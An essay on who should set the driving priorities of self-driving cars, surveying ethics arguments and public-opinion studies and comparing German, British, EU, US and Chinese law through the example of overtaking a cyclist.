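Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that drivers would be less safe if they all chose their own settings than if a single setting were compulsory. In *Autonomous cars*, a set of student slides about their paper, Pan (2022) gives their example of three people in two cars. One person rides alone, the other two ride together, and everyone is equally likely to be in any seat.

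Suppose one car carries one person and another carries two, everyone in one of the cars will die, and each car is equally likely to control which. If both cars have to minimize deaths, the person riding alone always dies, so there is one death. If each car protects its own occupants, one person dies half the time and two die the other half, for an average of 1.5 deaths. For someone equally likely to be any of the three people, the chance of dying rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

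The same assumptions give the chances when one of the three, whom Gogoll and Müller call Johanna, chooses differently from the others:

| Johanna's chance of dying | Others minimize deaths | Others protect themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Johanna minimizes deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Johanna protects herself | 1/6 | 1/2 |

If only Johanna protects herself, her risk of dying is 1/6, because she rides alone a third of the time and then dies only if the other car is in control. Protecting herself lowers her risk whatever the others do, by either a half or a quarter. The other two can reason the same way, so all three protect themselves and face a risk of 1/2 instead of 1/3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best individual choice leaves everyone worse off. Gogoll and Müller want the government to prevent it by prescribing one setting that minimizes harm to everyone affected.

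Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He argues that a selfish setting treats other people merely as means, since pedestrians haven't agreed to die for a passenger. He argues that a mandatory setting also treats people merely as means, on the state's behalf, and takes a moral decision away from individuals. He would give cars no rule for choosing one life over another. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reaches a similar practical conclusion for technical reasons, arguing that a car should brake by default in a crash because it can't predict the results of swerving well enough.

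That may be a sensible answer for emergencies, but it doesn't help with passing. A car that overtakes a cyclist has to leave a gap of some size, so it can't go without a setting.

The prisoner's dilemma doesn't fit the cyclist case well either. Johanna might be in either car, so she has a selfish reason to want a common rule. But drivers who choose close passes endanger cyclists and lose little themselves, unless they also cycle. A common rule would slow those drivers down and give them almost nothing in return. The argument for it is fairness to the cyclist, and a government can't count on drivers supporting it out of self-interest.

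### Approving of a car and wanting to own one

Experiments suggest that people judge other people's cars differently from their own. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys of US residents. The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, paid them 25 cents each and excluded those who failed an attention check, typically about 10%.

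| Study | Participants | What they judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 182 | Whether a car should sacrifice one passenger or kill ten pedestrians | 76% thought sacrificing the passenger was more moral |
| 2 | 451 | The same choice with 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved when it saved only one, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely they were to buy each kind of car, imagining a family member on board | Median of 19 out of 100 for a car that minimizes deaths, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
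| 4 | 267 | How to divide 100 points among different algorithms | The one that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for their own |
| 5 | 376 | Whether the law should enforce such sacrifices | Average agreement below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely they were to buy a car with and without such regulation | Median of 21 with regulation, 59 without |

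Bonnefon and colleagues warn that requiring cars to minimize deaths, even by sacrificing their passengers, could increase deaths if it puts people off buying cars that are safer overall. Suppose, for illustration, that self-driving cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year and the rule would prevent another 10. If the rule delayed the cars by a year, it would take about a thousand years to make up for the 10,000 deaths they would have prevented in that time.

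But the surveys don't show that such a delay would happen. Respondents said whether they would buy a product that almost none of them had used, and they had to picture their own deaths in the scenarios. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that the gap in Study 6 reflects opinion on a very new issue and might not last. Ordering a robotaxi is also a much smaller commitment than buying a car.

Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024), in *Should it stay, or swerve?*, later tested the moral half of the result by surveying a representative sample of 1,317 people in Sweden. Respondents imagined a rock falling in front of a car, which could hit the rock and kill its passengers, or swerve and kill pedestrians on a crossing. Each respondent made up to ten choices, with one to five passengers and one to five pedestrians. They sacrificed the passengers in 78% of choices. The share was 61% when the pedestrians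 were jaywalking and 89% when the pedestrians were children.

This survey result supports the finding that people approve of cars that sacrifice their passengers, but it suggests a different reason. Only 20% of respondents always saved the larger number of people. The average respondent would sacrifice a lone pedestrian only if the car carried about four people, which seems to reflect reluctance to run over a bystander more than a wish to save the most lives. The survey asked how cars should be programmed, not which car people would buy, so it didn't test whether people would buy the cars they approve of. Frank and colleagues came closer to testing this in 2019, in experiments cited by Habla and colleagues. People's choices in those experiments depended partly on whether they took the passenger's or the pedestrian's perspective.

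The gap may be smaller in ordinary driving. Passengers in the simulator study by Basu and colleagues tended to prefer a more cautious style than their own driving, and a cautious pass is usually good for the cyclist too. The passenger's and cyclist's interests conflict mainly over waiting, which none of these surveys covered.

### Counting the public's preferences

If neither drivers' own choices nor their buying habits protect other people, a guideline could come from the public as a whole. Paulo and colleagues defend public surveys partly on democratic grounds. They argue that laws change, and that a legislature may consider what the majority wants as long as it respects constitutional rights. They also argue that if public judgement had no bearing on what is right, a few people would impose their morality on everyone else.

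Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair propose a method in a 2025 book that Hölzer reviews. Their method builds on work by Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, who would first filter out preferences that result from bias or bad survey design. The better a policy then fits both the remaining preferences and established moral theories, the more support it has. Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker.

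They apply the method to whether a car should favor the young. Visitors to the Moral Machine wanted the car to do so, but most people in Bigman and Gray's second study preferred equal treatment when they could choose it. Moral theories also disagree. Kantian ethics forbids distinctions by personal features, while a utilitarian might count the years of life each person has left. They resolve the disagreement by appealing to the right to non-discrimination and conclude that the car should ignore age.

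Hölzer, who works on driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the review as a doctoral candidate, finds the method incomplete. It doesn't specify how much weight to give preferences relative to theory, and human rights may rule out some options without determining which of the rest to choose. He also disputes a figure central to the book. Paulo and Kirchmair write that 81.6% of people in the same study still wanted to save the larger number when they could choose equal treatment, but Hölzer reads the study's supplementary data as showing that 81.6% chose equal treatment. If he is right, the book loses much of the evidence for what Paulo and Kirchmair call its most important finding.

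The method would be of limited help in setting passing distances. Suppose most residents want cars to leave narrow gaps when passing, to shorten their trips. Utilitarianism might allow this if enough drivers saved enough time, but a theory that protects each individual probably wouldn't. Human rights could then rule out plainly dangerous passes, but they wouldn't settle whether the gap should be 1.2 or 1.5 metres.

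Paulo and colleagues also worry about this kind of vote. Their example is a population that is 70% elderly and votes for cars to save the elderly over the young. They would let a majority decide only where the vote isn't directed against an identifiable minority. On a street where drivers greatly outnumber cyclists, almost any vote on the gap could be directed against cyclists. A city could reduce the problem by requiring a majority of cyclists as well as of all residents, but cyclists could then veto reasonable compromises.

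### Manufacturers and legislatures

Manufacturers know best what a car can do. Hölzer points out that current systems can't reliably recognize a person's age or social status, and can't always count the people in a group. A guideline that relied on these features would fail even if many people had voted for it. Manufacturers may also have to pay damages when their cars hurt someone, which gives them a reason to be careful.

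Manufacturers also have a conflict of interest, because their customers are the people inside the car. Contissa and colleagues expect market pressure to favor settings that protect passengers by putting pedestrians at greater risk. The Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School asks whether companies should adopt the buyer's self-interest or follow some other ethical framework. Liability only partly corrects for this conflict. It rewards avoiding blame, which isn't always the same as avoiding harm, as nuTonomy's experiment with at-fault collisions showed. A close pass that frightens a cyclist without touching them will rarely cost the manufacturer anything. Manufacturers' expertise qualifies them to say which features a car can detect, but not to decide how much risk a cyclist should bear.

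A legislature can bind every manufacturer, and voters can replace its members. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025) argues that people need to know the principles behind a car's decisions and be able to agree to them, which calls for a public framework. A majority can be morally wrong, as Bracanović would reply, but cars have to act while people disagree, and a legislature at least gives the losing side a regular chance to reopen the question.

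Setting priorities through legislation is slow. Germany appointed its ethics commission in 2016 and passed its law on autonomous driving in 2021. In those five years, a manufacturer could have changed its cars' behavior dozens of times with software updates. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, credits Germany with leading the world, yet still has to discuss how far the law regulates moral dilemmas at all. Legislatures are better suited to deciding whom the rules must protect and who sets specific values, such as the passing distance on wet roads, than to choosing those values themselves.

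### Standards for a role instead of preferences

The arguments so far mostly assume that a car should follow somebody's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems in general. It says that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, that these preferences change with context, and that some of the values can't be measured on one scale. Adding up many people's preferences can also produce a result that nobody ought to accept. The paper proposes that each system instead meet standards suited to its social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system.

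A human taxi driver already works under standards of this kind. A passenger can ask the driver to hurry, but a good driver won't frighten a cyclist to do it, however much the passenger would pay. The driver doesn't need to weigh the passenger's wish against the cyclist's fear, because scaring people isn't part of the job.

The difference between a preference and a standard affects what a city should ask its residents. Asked how they would like their own car to pass a cyclist, someone in a hurry could sincerely choose a quick, narrow pass. The same person could rule out that pass if asked what no car should be allowed to do to a cyclist. Participants in Study 4 did something similar when they rated an algorithm highly for other people's cars but not for their own. However, most people in Study 5 didn't want the law to enforce the sacrifice they approved of, so agreement on what is right doesn't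 guarantee agreement on a binding standard.

Preference models are still needed even with agreed standards. Negotiators need to know how much cyclists mind a close pass and how much drivers mind waiting, and the agreed standard must be in a form the planner can calculate with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves list CP-nets among the ways to represent incomplete preferences. Negotiation is also biased toward manufacturers, who can send lawyers to every meeting when cyclists probably can't. Even so, standards seem the better target wherever a choice affects someone outside the car. For cabin temperature or ride smoothness, only the driver's preference matters.

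### Public limits with private choice inside them

That division suggests a mixed arrangement, in which a public body sets limits that protect other people and the driver chooses freely within them. Several proposals already resemble this. Contissa and colleagues want a legal threshold on the knob, Millar wants drivers to decide only some questions, and Censi and colleagues' rulebook lets manufacturers and drivers refine a public ranking without overturning it.

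The arrangement can protect safety without sacrificing autonomy. In *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, Santoni de Sio and Fossa connect autonomy with social deliberation as well as self-determination. On that view, people exercise their autonomy when they help decide how cars should behave on their street, even if they don't own a car.

Higher insurance premiums for selfish settings would be a softer alternative to limiting them. They would discourage some drivers and help pay for injuries. But rich drivers could buy the right to endanger cyclists, who would be compensated only after being hurt.

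Someone still has to pick the tolerance. If drivers picked it, impatient ones could set it to 1, and the guideline would no longer restrain them. If manufacturers picked it, they could compete for customers by offering generous tolerances. Even if someone else set a strict tolerance, manufacturers could get around it through the modelling choices that affect the preference distance.

A public body is the best remaining candidate, but it would have to set the features and the distance measure as well as the number. It could then ask cyclists and drivers which simulated passes they accept, and adjust the number after complaints. A city might do this for its own streets, within national limits that keep the rules from changing too much from one city to the next.

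A legislature would have to appoint that body, and most of the legislature's voters may be drivers. This is another reason to use evidence of harm to set the limit on the cyclist's risk first, and then apply the tolerance only within that limit.

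## Who sets the priorities under current law

Having a public body set a tolerance for driver priorities is still only a proposal. Currently, governments set general standards for self-driving cars, and manufacturers choose the passing gaps, waiting times and speeds meant to meet them. The table compares the main rules, although parts of the British and Chinese rules are not yet in force.

| | Who sets the priorities, and how precisely | Room to break traffic rules | Who answers for a breach |
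| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | Parliament puts human life first and forbids weighing people by personal characteristics. The manufacturer decides most of the rest | None for the car alone, but a human supervisor can approve a manoeuvre | The vehicle's keeper pays for injuries. Where the car still has a driver, the driver has duties too |
| Great Britain | Ministers set general principles, which Parliament has to approve | An "acceptably low risk" of an infraction | The company responsible for the self-driving system |
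| European Union | The car has to pass tests and pose no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer proposes how to measure that risk | None in general | Mostly a matter for national law |
| California | State traffic law applies, and state agencies issue permits | None in general | The company |
| China | Ministries restrict where pilot cars can drive | Pilot cars keep to one lane of closed roads, so the question rarely arises | The carmaker while the system is driving, under a draft law |

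### Germany

German law sets the top priority for self-driving cars. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, which parliament passed in 2021, covers cars that operate without a driver in an approved area. Such a car needs an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must consider what is at stake, with human life as the highest priority. If every option endangers somebody's life, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics. The ethics commission had recommended much the same in 2017, but its rules weren't binding.

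The ranking leaves many questions unanswered even for emergencies. The number of people in danger is not a personal characteristic, so the wording neither clearly forbids nor clearly requires a car to hit one person instead of two. Paulo and colleagues call the German regulation of such dilemmas ambiguous. The ranking settles even less about ordinary driving, because it doesn't cover how to weigh delay against risk.

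The Act is stricter about traffic rules. As passed in 2021, it requires the car to stop safely if it could continue only by breaking one. The car then suggests a manoeuvre to its technical supervisor, a person who can approve it remotely. For example, if a broken-down van blocks a lane beside a solid line, the car must stop and request approval to continue. Behind a slow cyclist, the car can keep following without breaking any rule, so this requirement does not apply, even if the passenger is impatient.

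Cars that still have a driver come under older sections of the same Act, which Haufe's *§§ 1–6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften* reproduces. The automated system must be able to follow the traffic rules, and the manufacturer must give a binding declaration that it can. Whoever switches the system on still counts as the driver and may look away from the road, but must take over at once when the system signals or when it obviously can no longer handle the situation. German law also makes the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner or the fleet company, liable for injuries regardless of fault.

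The federal states have some influence over where driverless cars operate. The Bundesrat (2021), the chamber that represents the states, noted that the bill allowed such cars only in an area approved by the authority responsible under state law. That authority could keep the cars off a street, but approving an area doesn't determine how they pass cyclists there. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), by the digital industry association Bitkom, calls for centralizing these approvals and eventually harmonizing them across the EU. It also argues that extending an area to adjacent streets shouldn't require a new approval every time. That would save companies a lot of paperwork, but it would also remove one of the few points at which a more local authority can object.

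### Great Britain

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets ministers authorize a car that can drive itself "safely and legally". The Act defines "legally" as driving with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". This tolerance limits how often the car breaks the law, but not how far it departs from a community guideline. The Act also doesn't set a numerical limit. If ministers accepted one infraction per 10,000 miles, a fleet that drove a million miles a day could commit 100 infractions a day.

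The tolerance applies when ministers decide whether to authorize a car, and it doesn't excuse infractions afterwards. An infraction is anything the car does that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a person were driving. A single infraction gives ministers grounds to change, suspend or withdraw the authorization. They can also order the company to prevent similar infractions, fine it, or make it compensate road users for "loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance". A cyclist frightened by a passing car that didn't touch them could therefore receive compensation if the pass was an infraction or the company had failed to meet a regulatory requirement.

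The authorized self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, is responsible for all this. A journey without anyone ready to take over also needs a licensed operator, which deals with problems on the way. A person who sits at the controls while the car drives itself is, with some exceptions, immune from prosecution for how it drives. This immunity could affect which driver priorities companies offer. If someone chooses a hurried setting and the car then commits an infraction, the company is responsible, so it has a good reason not to offer settings that lead to infractions. With Tesla's supervised system in the United States, by contrast, the driver is responsible for what the car does in "Mad Max" mode.

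What counts as "safely" depends on a Statement of Safety Principles. Ministers have to consult businesses, road users and road-safety groups before they write it, and both Houses of Parliament have to approve the first version. Until then, ministers can't authorize any car under the Act.

The Act requires the principles to aim for self-driving cars that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". During their review, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had proposed that standard and two alternatives: a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and a standard safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general but otherwise disagreed, so the commissions recommended that ministers choose the standard.

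In June 2026 the government published a draft statement in which it proposed the lowest standard the Act allows, matching a careful and competent driver. Several respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this unambitious for a machine that never gets tired. The government answered that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that a higher one would add to international requirements and delay cars that could prevent accidents. It also pointed out that a careful and competent driver is better than an average one, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

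The draft has ten principles and no numerical target. The government argues that small early fleets won't produce enough data to show whether a car meets a target, and that crash figures arrive too late to help with authorization. Both points are sound for crash rates but weaker for behavior that engineers can measure on a test track, such as how much room a car leaves when passing a cyclist.

Four of the principles would affect such a pass. Cars should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, and be considerate around cyclists and others who are more at risk. Any human driving data that developers use should sufficiently represent unimpaired, attentive and rule-abiding British drivers. The last principle counts against training a car on local drivers who habitually pass too closely, a problem that the German ranking doesn't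 address. None of the ten principles covers settings that let a driver choose a faster or more cautious style.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). A day later, in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the industry association ITS UK called the draft a strong and sensible foundation. The part of the Act containing the authorization scheme was not in force in June 2026, and the government intends to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

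### The British local veto

In Britain, local authorities can block some robotaxi services even before the rest of the Act takes effect. Companies can apply for permits to run small pilot services under regulations that Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services* (2026) dates to 15 May 2026. A national agency grants the permits, but in England it needs the local taxi licensing authority's consent for a taxi-like service. A bus-like service needs consent from the body that controls bus franchises, where there is one.

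According to the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the authority has six weeks to consent or refuse. If it doesn't answer, or refuses without written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. A valid refusal ends the application, and the Act provides no specific right of appeal.

The guidance also says authorities needn't assess whether the car can drive safely and legally, because national agencies do that. It suggests they consider local transport policy, the area and hours of service, the number of vehicles, and where empty cars will wait. But the Act sets no criteria for consent, and the guidance's list isn't exhaustive. An authority that cares about close passes could tell a company before the formal request that its consent depends on a wider gap. It's unclear whether a refusal on that ground would survive a legal challenge, so the authority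 would do well to tie the refusal to an existing policy on cycling or road danger.

This is the clearest exception to the rule that communities have no formal say. But the authority votes on a whole service and can't attach its own conditions to the permit, so it might have to reject a useful service to prevent one kind of manoeuvre. It also has no vote on privately owned cars.

Transport for London (TfL) licenses the city's ordinary taxis but has limited power over self-driving cars. *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026) points out that TfL has no say over tests and only one opportunity to consent to a passenger service. The committee wants the government to transfer permit-issuing powers to TfL. The Department for Transport (2026) defends the present arrangement, saying that the law commissions recommended it and that it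 is part of a national structure.

Both sides have a reasonable case. A company would struggle to write different software for every borough, and few boroughs employ people who could check it. But the committee doubted that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's streets, and a national agency may know those streets less well than TfL does. As of October 2026, TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide but hadn't given a date. Requiring data on close passes in that guidance would be a modest way to use the veto without refusing anyone.

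### The European Union and the United Nations

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the rules for type approval of fully automated vehicles, the official confirmation that a model may go on sale. It requires the car to follow the traffic rules of the country where it drives. Like the German Act, it forbids weighing people by personal characteristics when lives are at risk. It also forbids the car from prioritizing the lives of people inside it over those of people outside, which would rule out the most selfish settings of the ethical knob.

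For everything less than that, the manufacturer has considerable freedom. It sets the acceptance criteria, the level of risk at which it considers the car safe enough, and must justify them to the approval authority. The regulation gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation, but the manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the car poses no unreasonable risk. At an average of 30 km/h, ten million hours is 300 million kilometres. An average death rate hardly restricts how a car passes cyclists. A car model could meet it by protecting its passengers very well while leaving cyclists slightly worse off, which the EU's expert group had wanted to prevent.

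Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, identifies three ways the regulation departs from traditional vehicle testing. It limits approval to an operational design domain, the places and conditions for which the car is designed. It requires tests of how the whole system behaves in chosen scenarios, where older rules required inspections of individual components. It also relies on road tests and monitoring after the car is on sale. Eriksson concludes that approval doesn't resolve the uncertainties about how these cars behave. Regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology afterwards, and the public become subjects in a continuing experiment.

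The second change matters most for priorities. In a scenario test, an examiner can see that a car passed a cyclist without hitting them, but not whether it ranks the cyclist's comfort above saving two seconds. Two cars with opposite priorities could both pass the test if time and clearance never conflict in the scenario. Testers could add scenarios where they do, but somebody would first have to decide which behavior should pass.

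Continuous adjustment isn't necessarily bad. A car that nobody could change after approval would keep its mistakes, and Waymo's school-bus problem appeared only after a software update. Eriksson's criticism is strongest where the people exposed to the experiment have no say in the adjustments. For example, a cyclist who reports a close pass has no guarantee of influencing the next version.

According to CCAM's *Interpretation of EU Regulation on the Type Approval of Automated Driving Systems*, the regulation was unfamiliar enough that the European Commission later published an interpretation of it, with six appendices. National law still largely governs liability for a breach. *Regulating driving automation in the EU* criticizes EU lawmakers for concentrating on technical standards and proposes a way to allocate criminal liability when a self-driving car causes serious harm.

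A United Nations body has developed a global regulation that requires automated driving systems to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", a standard close to Britain's. Manufacturers need a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is free from unreasonable risk. In June 2026 the British government expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it. The regulation has already influenced Britain, which gave consistency with it as a reason for not choosing a higher standard.

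The phrase "careful and competent driver" still needs an interpretation. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering an unusually concrete one, which is somebody good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. An examiner could judge a pass by that standard without a numerical limit, but two examiners might disagree about the same pass.

### The United States

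In the United States, the federal regulator, NHTSA, regulates vehicle safety and can seek a recall, while states write the traffic rules and decide who may operate on their roads. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal official approves a car's priorities in advance, and regulators learn about them mostly from incidents.

Two federal proposals would mainly add paperwork, and neither would rank avoiding delay against reducing risk. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would submit to outside assessment and share more data. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill from early 2026, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case and would limit what states can regulate. A safety case could show how a company trades delay against risk, if regulators asked for that.

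In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, officers in the state have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. California's Department of Motor Vehicles can also restrict or suspend a company's permit, and it has used this power to close the freeways to Waymo.

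A notice requires a violation, so it doesn't cover decisions that the law leaves open. California requires three feet between a passing car and a cyclist. If traffic or the road makes that impossible, the driver may pass at a reasonable speed when it wouldn't endanger the cyclist. A robotaxi that passes slowly with less than three feet might be acting lawfully, and its software needs a working definition of "endanger". State agencies issue the permits, and cities have no veto like the British one.

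### China

China's first approved cars with Level 3 automation, which drive themselves but need a person ready to take over, raise few of these questions because of where they drive. *以立法推动技术之治与法律之治融合*, a November 2026 Legal Daily article on combining technical and legal control, reported that the industry ministry had approved two models. Both may drive themselves only in a single lane, on closed stretches of road without pedestrians. A second round of approvals was under way in October. Makers need to set few priorities under these limits, but they will have to set more if the ministry allows the cars to drive themselves on ordinary streets.

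Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, reports that Beijing appears inclined to make the carmaker liable for violations and crashes while a Level 3 system is active. The draft law would give the carmaker a strong reason to avoid obvious violations, but not to avoid close passes that harm nobody.

Huang Lin of Beijing Jiaotong University, one of the legal scholars quoted by Legal Daily, said that local rules under the national plans conflict over terms, over who is responsible first and over the basis of liability, so similar cases may end differently. Another, Kong Xiangwen of the University of International Business and Economics, proposed "acceptable risk" as the standard for admitting cars to the market. A third, Yang Jie of Southeast University, wanted legislation to assign blame and also consider how to turn legal safety requirements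 into control rules that the system can execute, which is the same task as building a rulebook.

### A narrow pass in Germany and Britain

Suppose a driverless taxi is following a cyclist through a town at 15 km/h. The passenger is late. A lorry is approaching, so the taxi can pass now with a gap of 1.2 metres or wait and leave more room.

Germany's road traffic regulations require a motor vehicle to leave a cyclist at least 1.5 metres in built-up areas and 2 metres elsewhere. The taxi has to obey traffic rules, so it has to wait, even if the passenger is in a hurry or the manufacturer thinks 1.2 metres is safe at low speed. The rule that human life comes first doesn't affect the outcome, because the ordinary traffic rules already require the taxi to wait.

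The result is probably the same in Britain, though less directly. Rule 163 of the Highway Code advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 mph, and more at higher speeds. Ignoring this advice isn't an offence in itself, but a court can take it into account. If Parliament approves the draft principles, a car designed to pass at 1.2 metres would be hard to get authorized, because the first principle includes the Highway Code. But ministers would only have to give the principles "particular regard", so they could accept an exception for very slow passes.

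If an authorized taxi then left only 1.2 metres on the road, ministers would have to ask whether a human driver would have committed an offence, such as careless driving, by doing the same. The driver quite possibly would have in the rain beside a wobbling child, but perhaps not on a dry street at walking pace. If it was an offence, the company could face an order, a fine or a claim for redress. If it wasn't, ministers could still review the authorization if such passes suggested that the car no longer drove safely.

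The German rule is easier to program and check, and it gives cyclists clear grounds for complaint. The British approach allows for circumstances, but nobody can be sure a car has left enough room until after the pass. Many manufacturers would presumably program 1.5 metres in both countries to be safe.

If the gap is 1.6 metres and the road is otherwise clear, the taxi may pass in either country. Neither country's rules determine whether it should wait ten seconds so that it can leave 2 metres, or how fast it should pass. The manufacturer decides, perhaps with a setting for the passenger. A community guideline could influence these decisions, but neither country has a formal procedure for producing one.

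### Who gets to see the manufacturer's choices

Manufacturers can argue that they should choose the details because they have the expertise, legislation is slow, and a number that suits one car may be wrong for another with longer braking distances. But in the cyclist example, the useful number came from ordinary traffic rules, which apply to every vehicle. Legislators may therefore achieve more by making traffic rules more precise than by adding ethical principles for self-driving cars.

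Manufacturers can make the choice and still disclose it. The British Act creates a public register of authorizations, which must identify the responsible company but need not list passing gaps or the weight given to delay. Ministers could require companies to share such information with public authorities. But the Act restricts disclosures that would harm a business's commercial interests, with some exceptions, and a company might argue that its weights are a trade secret. Publishing how the car behaves, such as the smallest gap it will accept at each speed, would reveal less about the software than publishing the weights, and would be more useful to cyclists.

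Ministers can also require police, highway authorities, TfL and London boroughs to report incidents. Local bodies could then draw attention to a bad priority, but only through incidents that might justify enforcement, and a close but legal pass usually wouldn't.

### Should the state pay for the risk it permits?

All these systems accept that self-driving cars will sometimes hurt people. Legal Theory Blog's *Ito on Permitted Risk in the Age of Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents Keiichi Ito's proposal that the authorities who accept this risk should also bear liability for it.

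Ito starts from permitted risk, a German legal doctrine under which society allows driving because it is useful, even though some accidents are certain to happen. When an accident does happen, however, the individual driver bears almost all of the burden. Ito considers this unbalanced even for human drivers, and untenable when no driver's judgement contributed to the crash. Ito proposes treating accidents in autonomous driving as legally justified and moving liability to the public authorities that approve and supervise the technology. Manufacturers would pay into a fund modelled on compensation for nuclear damage.

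An injured cyclist might benefit, since a fund could pay without first establishing which company or supplier was at fault. The proposal would also give regulators a financial reason to decide what "acceptably low risk" means. Eriksson's analysis gives the proposal some support. If the public are taking part in an experiment that regulators approved, it seems fair for the regulators to help insure them.

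The main objection is that the manufacturer still chooses most of the details. If every company contributed the same amount, one that programmed its cars to pass with little room could attract impatient customers while the fund paid for the injuries. Companies with worse safety records would have to contribute more, and the state would need to recover money from those that exceeded the permitted risk. An authority that had to pay for accidents might also become too cautious to approve cars that would save lives, or reluctant to admit that an approval was a mistake.

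It is also hard to know how much risk the state permitted. Suppose it had allowed a risk of 10 billionths per pass, where 1 would mean certain death for the cyclist. Over a billion passes, the permitted harm would be equivalent to ten deaths. If a company's cars caused three times as much, the fund could cover a third and the company the rest, even though nobody could tell which crashes belonged to which share. Without a limit, there would be no basis for dividing the cost. Neither the German Act nor the British draft contains a limit for passing a cyclist, so regulators would have to set one before they could take responsibility for the permitted risk.
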